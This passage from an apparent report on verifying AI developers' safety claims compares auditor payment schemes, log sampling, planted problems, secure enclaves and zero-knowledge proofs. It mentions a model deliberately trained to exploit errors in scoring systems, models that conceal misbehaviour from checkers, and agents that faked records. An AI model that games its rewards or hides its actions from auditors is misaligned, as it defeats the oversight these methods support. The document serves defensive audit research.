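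Their main historical example is the credit rating industry before 2008. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and could try another agency if the first refused a top rating. Duflo and colleagues cite research that tests more directly whether this conflict of interest affects ratings. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

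Capture can also happen without payment. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, so both may overlook the same problem. They want laws to cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophes, and they consider the trend towards embedding evaluators inside companies a step towards capture. Charnock and colleagues disagree about embedding, believing that good contract terms can manage its dangers. Beim's report supports the worry about closeness, but the accounting studies suggest that evaluators who never stay long enough to understand a company will miss more. Neither group has evidence from AI to settle this.

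Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the verification organisation, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the fund. Verification organisations could not sell advice to companies they assess, and evaluators could not assess a company if they or close relatives held its shares. The payment arrangement is close to the one in the Gujarat trial.

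| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | Rules on independence | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | State certificate; at most three years in a row with one plant | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers select by lottery; a central pool pays | As before, plus random re-checks and, later, pay for accuracy | The plant and the regulator |
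| Illinois Act | The developer | No financial interest either way; no pay based on results | The developer in full; the state and public with redactions |
| EU Code | The developer selects | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | The AI Office, within the limits of confidentiality |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | A fund administrator, using compulsory fees | No advisory work; shareholders withdraw | The company and an oversight body in full; the public gets a structured statement |

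The proposal would also change what happens when a developer withholds evidence. Before testing, the evaluator would set out its questions and the information it needed, and a neutral authority would settle disputes over access. If the developer still didn't provide the evidence, the evaluator could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so the developer could no longer get a clean report by limiting what the evaluator saw.

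A common fund would need legislation, and interested parties could try to influence its administrator. If a central body always picked the same few organisations, they might also miss the same problems across the industry. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review samples of each organisation's work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" on that model, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

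Other American proposals contain parts of this design. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That gives developers a reason to volunteer, but also a stronger reason to choose a lenient verifier.

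## Ways to check a report without trusting its author

Rules about who chooses and pays an auditor make honest reports more likely, but readers still have to trust the auditor. Other methods produce evidence that a sceptic can test. The easiest takes almost no effort, while a mathematical proof that a model gave a particular answer can take weeks of computing.

### Re-running some of the tests

The simplest check is to repeat a sample of the developer's tests, as the Gujarat researchers did with 20% of the auditors' pollution readings. Suppose a developer reports 40 results and has inflated four of them. Re-running eight tests at random gives an evaluator a 61% chance of including at least one of the four, and re-running 20 gives a 95% chance. The evaluator should choose which tests to re-run after the developer has reported, because otherwise the developer could report only those results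 accurately.

A matching score is good evidence that the developer reported its test honestly, but no evidence that the test was good, because the re-run repeats any flaw in the questions or grading. The evaluator must also trust that the developer has supplied the same model it tested.

A mismatch is harder to interpret. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same model weights on 128 office tasks through two commercial hosting services. The model scored 26 on one and 62 on the other. The first service rejected requests with more than four images, although some tasks needed 13. The second cut answers off at an eighth of the length it advertised. Someone who knew only the model's name could easily have accused an honest developer of exaggerating, so a fair re-run has to use the same hosting service and settings as well as the same model.

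Outsiders have re-run public benchmarks on most leading models, usually at modest cost. ARC Prize's most expensive test of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000. Outsiders re-run a developer's internal tests less often because the developer has to hand over the questions, the software and often an unreleased model.

### Committing to tests and thresholds in advance

Re-running a test cannot show whether the developer chose its threshold after seeing the score. To rule that out, the developer can write down its tests, thresholds and the verdict each result would lead to, then publish a cryptographic hash of the document before testing begins.

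A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the text, so dangerous details can stay secret until the developer releases the document. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. If the document is short enough to guess, such as a single number, the developer should add some random text before calculating the hash.

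The date has to come from somewhere the developer does not control, such as a newspaper or a public register. Even then, the hash proves only that the document existed by that date. The developer may already have run the tests in private. It could also publish hashes of ten plans with ten different thresholds and later reveal whichever one suits it. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a paper on verifying AI computations, discusses the same trick and proposes an independent registry that accepts exactly one record for each task.

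Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, but deciding beforehand what would count as bad news is harder. Anthropic set no threshold for bad news before its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, so it had nothing to commit to. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) would extend the rule to summary scores, so that anyone who combines several measures into one would have to declare the weights before scoring.

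Dates can show whether researchers set a standard before they ran a test. Stenstrom and colleagues used a hashed plan to test eleven AI systems, but they completed their minimum requirements for hosting services on 13 August 2026, more than two weeks after running the model on the two services that failed those requirements. A third service passed the requirements before its run began. Because the researchers disclosed this order, readers can see that only the third service faced a standard fixed beforehand. However, the researchers keep their tasks secret, so nobody outside the team can judge whether the tasks were fair.

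### Random samples of logs

Logs record what a model did in real work, which can include situations that nobody thought to test. A checker who reads a random sample of logs and finds nothing wrong can calculate an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves.

If a fraction p of transcripts contain the reported behavior, the chance that n random transcripts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A checker who finds no cases in n random transcripts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If the checker would spot only a share q of the cases, the limit rises to about 3/(nq).

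Suppose a checker who would recognise half of all cases of misbehaviour reads 3,000 transcripts and finds none. The limit is 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%, which still allows 2,000 cases in a million runs. Lowering the limit to ten cases in a million would take 600,000 transcripts. Random sampling is therefore good at ruling out common misbehaviour but not rare disasters. It also works poorly when a model conceals what it is doing. If the checker would recognise only 1% of cases, finding none in 3,000 transcripts is still consistent with a rate of 10%.

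The calculation fails if the company picks the sample, because it assumes that every transcript had the same chance of selection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20,000 of a million runs. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 of these, and the checker would spot about 30. But if the company's monitoring had flagged all 20,000 and staff removed them before sampling, the checker would find none and report an upper limit of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Staff could also bias the sample without meaning to deceive anyone, for instance by choosing conversations they considered typical.

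Lim and Yong have the party under examination seal its whole record before anyone draws the sample. If that party can influence the draw, it can keep changing the record until the sample misses the false part. On a small model, each attempt took them 12.5 milliseconds. A developer could do the same with its logs by publishing a hash of the full set before a public lottery picks the transcripts the checker reads. The checker would still have to trust that the set was complete when the developer sealed it.

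Reading is the main cost. Analysing the Hugging Face transcripts cost roughly $300 each in computing credits, although they were exceptionally long.

Reports on leading developers have already used small random checks. The Hugging Face investigators checked 100 random messages from the agents' board and traced all but one to agents in their set, so they could be fairly confident that no more than about 5% of the messages came from agents missing from it. Anthropic's check of 30 red-teaming transcripts for misuse by contractors was less informative. If staff drew the 30 from all 378 flagged transcripts, about 35 of the 378 could still have shown misuse. The company also did the checking itself.

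### Planted problems

The limit on misbehaviour depends heavily on q, which checkers usually have to guess. They could measure it by having someone else plant known problems in the material and counting how many they find. These could be doctored transcripts, or a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

Ten planted problems are too few to estimate q precisely. A checker who finds eight of them seems to have a q of 80%, but a checker who spots only half of all problems would find at least eight about one time in 18. Even finding all ten would show only that q is probably above 74%.

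*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the automated systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the only team without access to the model's internals and training data failed. One team's failure is weak evidence about the value of access, but the exercise showed that at least some auditors could find a problem of this kind.

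The result applies to real problems only if the planted ones are about as hard to find. A developer that chooses the planted problems could make them too easy, and an evaluator who knows how many there are will keep searching until they have found that number. A third party could choose them instead, which would avoid both difficulties but require access to the developer's systems. Doctoring transcripts is easier than training a faulty model, which takes specialist work. The Hugging Face investigators could have used doctored transcripts to test their AI readers, which at first overlooked the agents' faked entries.

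The experiment at Anthropic used a model built for it. The method is most useful for checking a claim that a commercial model lacks something, because it tests the search that the claim is based on.

### Publishing transcripts and test code

A reader who has the transcripts can check an evaluator's interpretation. They may find that the grader marked a correct answer wrong, or that a frightening quotation came from a role-play. Other researchers who have the test code can run the same test on other models, and can vary the instructions to see how much the result depends on them.

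Publishing transcripts does not show that they are genuine or typical. Readers of Lemoine's conversation with LaMDA, for example, could not tell what he had left out. To help guard against selective release, a developer can arrange the hashes of many transcripts in a tree and publish one short code for the whole set, then later release a single transcript and prove that it belonged to the set. If the developer releases transcripts chosen by lottery, readers can apply the 3/n rule themselves.

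The main risk of publishing is that developers may train later models on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data, and another that found such leaks inflate scores more in larger models. Published transcripts can also expose users' private information or help an attacker.

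Secrecy also means that fewer people can check the questions for errors. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath's problems private and took about a year and a half to correct the errors in them. If more people had read the problems, they would probably have found some of those errors sooner. As a compromise, evaluators can publish each set of questions when they stop using it.

Researchers have published many prompts and answers from leading models, including Microsoft's examples from an early version of GPT-4. They less often publish complete sets, especially for tests on weapons.

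### Secure hardware

Secure hardware lets an evaluator test a developer's model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. In an ordinary test, at least one of them has to reveal its material to the other. The hardware can also certify which test was run on which model.

The hardware is an enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and signs a hash of the software running there. The evaluator and the developer each check that the hash matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall results and shuts down.

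Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, and hidden code could in principle be used to smuggle data out. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side hide code only if it uses functions from an approved list, none of which can send anything over a network.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind test of a proprietary model in the leading class. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. An earlier trial, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*,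 used only an open-source stand-in supplied by Anthropic.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it at under 7% for a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and almost zero for one with 70 billion.

An enclave still requires trust. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to work together to break its guarantees. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended mainly on the chip makers to keep Google from seeing their questions. Google also had physical control of the machines, and according to the survey, chip makers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attack for speed. The next test would be more convincing if it ran in a data centre that neither side owned.

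A certified score also doesn't show that customers are using the certified model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the public service in an enclave as well, so that each answer carries a signature linking it to the tested model. Their prototype ran on ordinary processors without a graphics chip, which made it about 100 times slower than a normal set-up and nearly 22 times as expensive. They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51% on a test of general knowledge and the full one 59%, so a certificate for one would be misleading about the other.

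Newer chips remove some of these limits. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between several graphics chips, which the largest models need. Tests of AI agents are harder to run inside an enclave, because many of them need internet access, which enclaves are designed to block.

A developer could also run many certified tests and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that privately tried 27 versions of a model on a popular ranking site and published the top scorer. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave send every result to a public register, which would make such selection visible.

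### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model. The developer first commits to the model's weights, much as it would commit to a document with a hash. It then produces a proof that a model with those weights gives this answer to this question. Anyone can verify the proof on their own computer without trusting a chip maker or cloud provider.

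The obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. A proof of one run took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to verify. Long answers take far more work because the model runs again for each token. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that, for a 2,000-token answer from a model about twice that size, committing to the computation would take roughly 23 days and proving it another 18. At that speed, a benchmark of 198 questions would take about 22 years on the same equipment.

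Researchers are trying several ways to make these checks faster. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time and is meant to produce proofs in minutes, which would be fast enough for an audit. The lightweight protocol that its designers compared with zkLLM commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, but it replaces the full cryptographic guarantee with an assumption about how models behave.

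Lim and Yong prove only a random sample of the steps. They needed about 21 minutes to prove the whole computation of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with text limited to eight tokens. In about the same time, they proved five of the 163 parts of a 70-billion-parameter model. If someone had altered one part in the middle of that computation, this check would have had less than a 2% chance of catching it.

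Their proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they might leak information about the model. They also apply to a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic. For the smaller model, that version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time, so a valid proof about it may not describe the model that customers use.

None of these measurements involves a leading model, and proving a full safety test on one is not yet feasible. With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer can also still read the evaluator's questions, which an enclave prevents. For now, the proofs would suit a dispute over one short, important answer better than a whole evaluation.

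### The AI Assurance Levels

Most audits will combine several methods, and readers need to know how much deception the combination could withstand. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What it requires | What a deceptive company could still hide | Estimated cost and readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system through an API, some internal documents, key interviews | Almost anything it set out to conceal | $300,000–$600,000; possible already |
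| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work; partial access to model internals, log samples, re-runs of internal tests, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
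| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks with secure hardware and tamper-evident logs; several audit teams, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Only methods unknown even to well-funded designers of such checks | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed large investments soon after January 2026 when they gave dates for the top two levels, and they stressed that their cost estimates were very uncertain. Brundage founded AVERI, which Fortune (2026) describes as a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, so he has a stake in the scale's success.

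Honest mistakes and deliberate lies call for different levels of audit. AAL-2 auditors can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but they assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They must also confirm that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditors, and they can follow major decisions as staff make them.

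METR's work at Anthropic in late 2026 resembles AAL-2, since METR had months of access to staff and internal documents. Brundage and colleagues had expected that level to become practical at about that time. The work falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic keeps some subjects off limits. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is closer to AAL-1 in length and breadth, although Transluce can see more internal material than an API would provide.

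A high level is mainly a measure of how much the auditor could know. Readers still cannot check the conclusion themselves if the company redacts most of the evidence.

### Matching the method to the claim

No method can directly confirm a judgement of overall risk. A sceptic can only check the narrower claims that support it.

| Method | Test score | Observed behaviour | Claim that something is absent | Judgement of overall risk |
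|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs | Strong if the model and settings match | Can show that common behaviour recurs | Weak: repeats the same search | Checks some of the evidence |
| Advance commitment | Prevents a later change of threshold | Little use | Fixes what would count as a finding | Fixes what would change the verdict |
| Random log samples | Little use | Estimate how often it happens | Set an upper limit on the rate | Support claims about real use |
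| Planted problems | Little use | Little use | Measure how good the search was | Show how far to rely on clean findings |
| Published transcripts and code | Let readers check the grading | Strong if the transcripts are genuine | Weak unless the set is complete or random | Expose the evidence to critics |
| Secure hardware | Strong: ties the score to one model and test | Can certify a transcript | Covers only the tests it ran | Checks some of the evidence |
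| Zero-knowledge proofs | Strong in principle, too slow for large models | Could certify one short answer | Little use | Little use |
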